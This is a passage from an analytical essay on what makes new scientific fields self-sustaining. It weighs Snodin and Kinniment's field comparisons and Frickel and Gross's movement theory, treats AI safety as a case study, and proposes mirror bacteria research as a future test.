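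The number of conditions present predicted fairly well whether a field would become self-sustaining the following year. Fields with fewer than 13 were unlikely to, while those with more than 20 had a good chance. Snodin takes this as weak evidence against the idea that a single well-chosen intervention can establish a field.

Money alone was not enough for a field to succeed. All eight successful fields had at least $1 million a year, in 1990 prices, from funders who accepted a high risk of failure, but both unsuccessful fields had also had such funding for ten years or more. In some successful fields, the funding arrived more than ten years before the field could sustain itself. Fields often succeeded without famous advocates or government interest, so neither seems necessary.

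All eight successful fields had early prototypes and faced no major opposition from mainstream scientists when they became self-sustaining, whereas the other two had no prototypes and did face opposition. The prototypes fit the capability explanation, since a working device shows that a technology is possible. The lack of opposition is closer to Frickel and Gross's emphasis on status and support within science.

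This pattern could easily be misleading because it includes only two unsuccessful fields. Snodin and Kinniment knew both from effective altruist and futurist circles, which may favour ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. They usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on each field and often recorded a condition as absent if they found no evidence of it. The same person judged when the conditions appeared and when the field succeeded, so one judgement could have influenced the other. Snodin found that the link with the number of conditions held when he left out three fields at random or moved the dates by a few years. This makes it less likely that the link depends on a few odd cases or slightly wrong dates, but it doesn't correct for a biased choice of fields.

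The timing of the prototypes is also less impressive than it looks. In all eight successful fields, the first prototype came after work on the technology began and no later than the year the field became self-sustaining. Across all the conditions, only about 44 per cent of first appearances fell within this period. At that rate, a given condition would have about a 0.1 per cent chance (0.44⁸) of doing so in all eight fields. But nobody can build a prototype before starting work on a technology, so prototypes had less opportunity to fall outside the period.

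AI safety does not fit neatly into this comparison because it aims to prevent harm, although it also develops methods such as RLHF. Its non-profit organisations are not yet self-sustaining by Snodin and Kinniment's definition, since one donor provides most of their philanthropic money. Safety research at the main AI conferences may be self-sustaining, because most recent papers have no known link to safety donors. This research reached that position even though many AI researchers dismissed the field's worries.

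### Could these theories turn out to be wrong?

Several of these theories can fit almost any result. Campos and Schiff discuss the "radical flank effect", in which radical activists make moderate ones look more reasonable to negotiate with. Researchers have also found cases in which radicals harmed their movement. Unless someone can predict which will happen, the theory can explain either success or failure.

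Ahmed faced a similar problem in 2022, when she asked her colleagues why their study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. They decided that the study would then help explain how excitement about AI makes people accept beliefs without much criticism. The community grew instead, and they explained how it spread its influence. Either study could have been worthwhile, but they could not tell from the framework which one they would write.

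Researchers have rarely tested Frickel and Gross's theory properly. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel says that other scholars had mostly added to the theory rather than challenged it. He thought that case studies could reveal little about the wider conditions that produce movements, and wanted researchers to compare many movements across disciplines and countries. He had not yet found a systematic way to identify movements, including those that fail.

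The four propositions describe what makes a movement more likely to emerge or succeed, so one exception cannot refute them. AI safety's low-status beginning is evidence against the first, but testing it properly would require checking whether movements with eminent founders appear more often than movements without them. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) treats the theory as an example of work on social mechanisms, the processes by which one thing leads to another. A mechanism can help explain what happened even if it can't be used to forecast, but in that case its success in explaining AI safety is weaker evidence that it is true.

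Later events support one general claim Frickel made to Muehlhauser, that movements in science regularly provoke organised opponents and that each side becomes better organised in response. In 2025 AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future to oppose regulation, and some safety donors began giving to candidates in response. But Frickel did not say when opposition would appear or how strong it would be, and most successful causes attract opponents.

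The interview also shows that AI safety's leaders were reading about how movements succeed. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, published it on MIRI's website. Frickel compared the theory to a recipe for experts who want to change their field. If people in AI safety followed that recipe, the factors the theory lists would be present whether or not they made the field grow.

A fairer test would score young fields now and check later whether they grew. Research on the dangers of mirror bacteria is a good candidate, because scientists have raised the alarm and a large donor already funds work on it. Frickel and Gross's conditions therefore suggest that the field will grow. The capability explanation, on its own, predicts that it will stall unless laboratories come visibly closer to making such bacteria. Researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as enough money, high status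 or a visible advance, as Snodin and Kinniment did when they set a minimum for funding.
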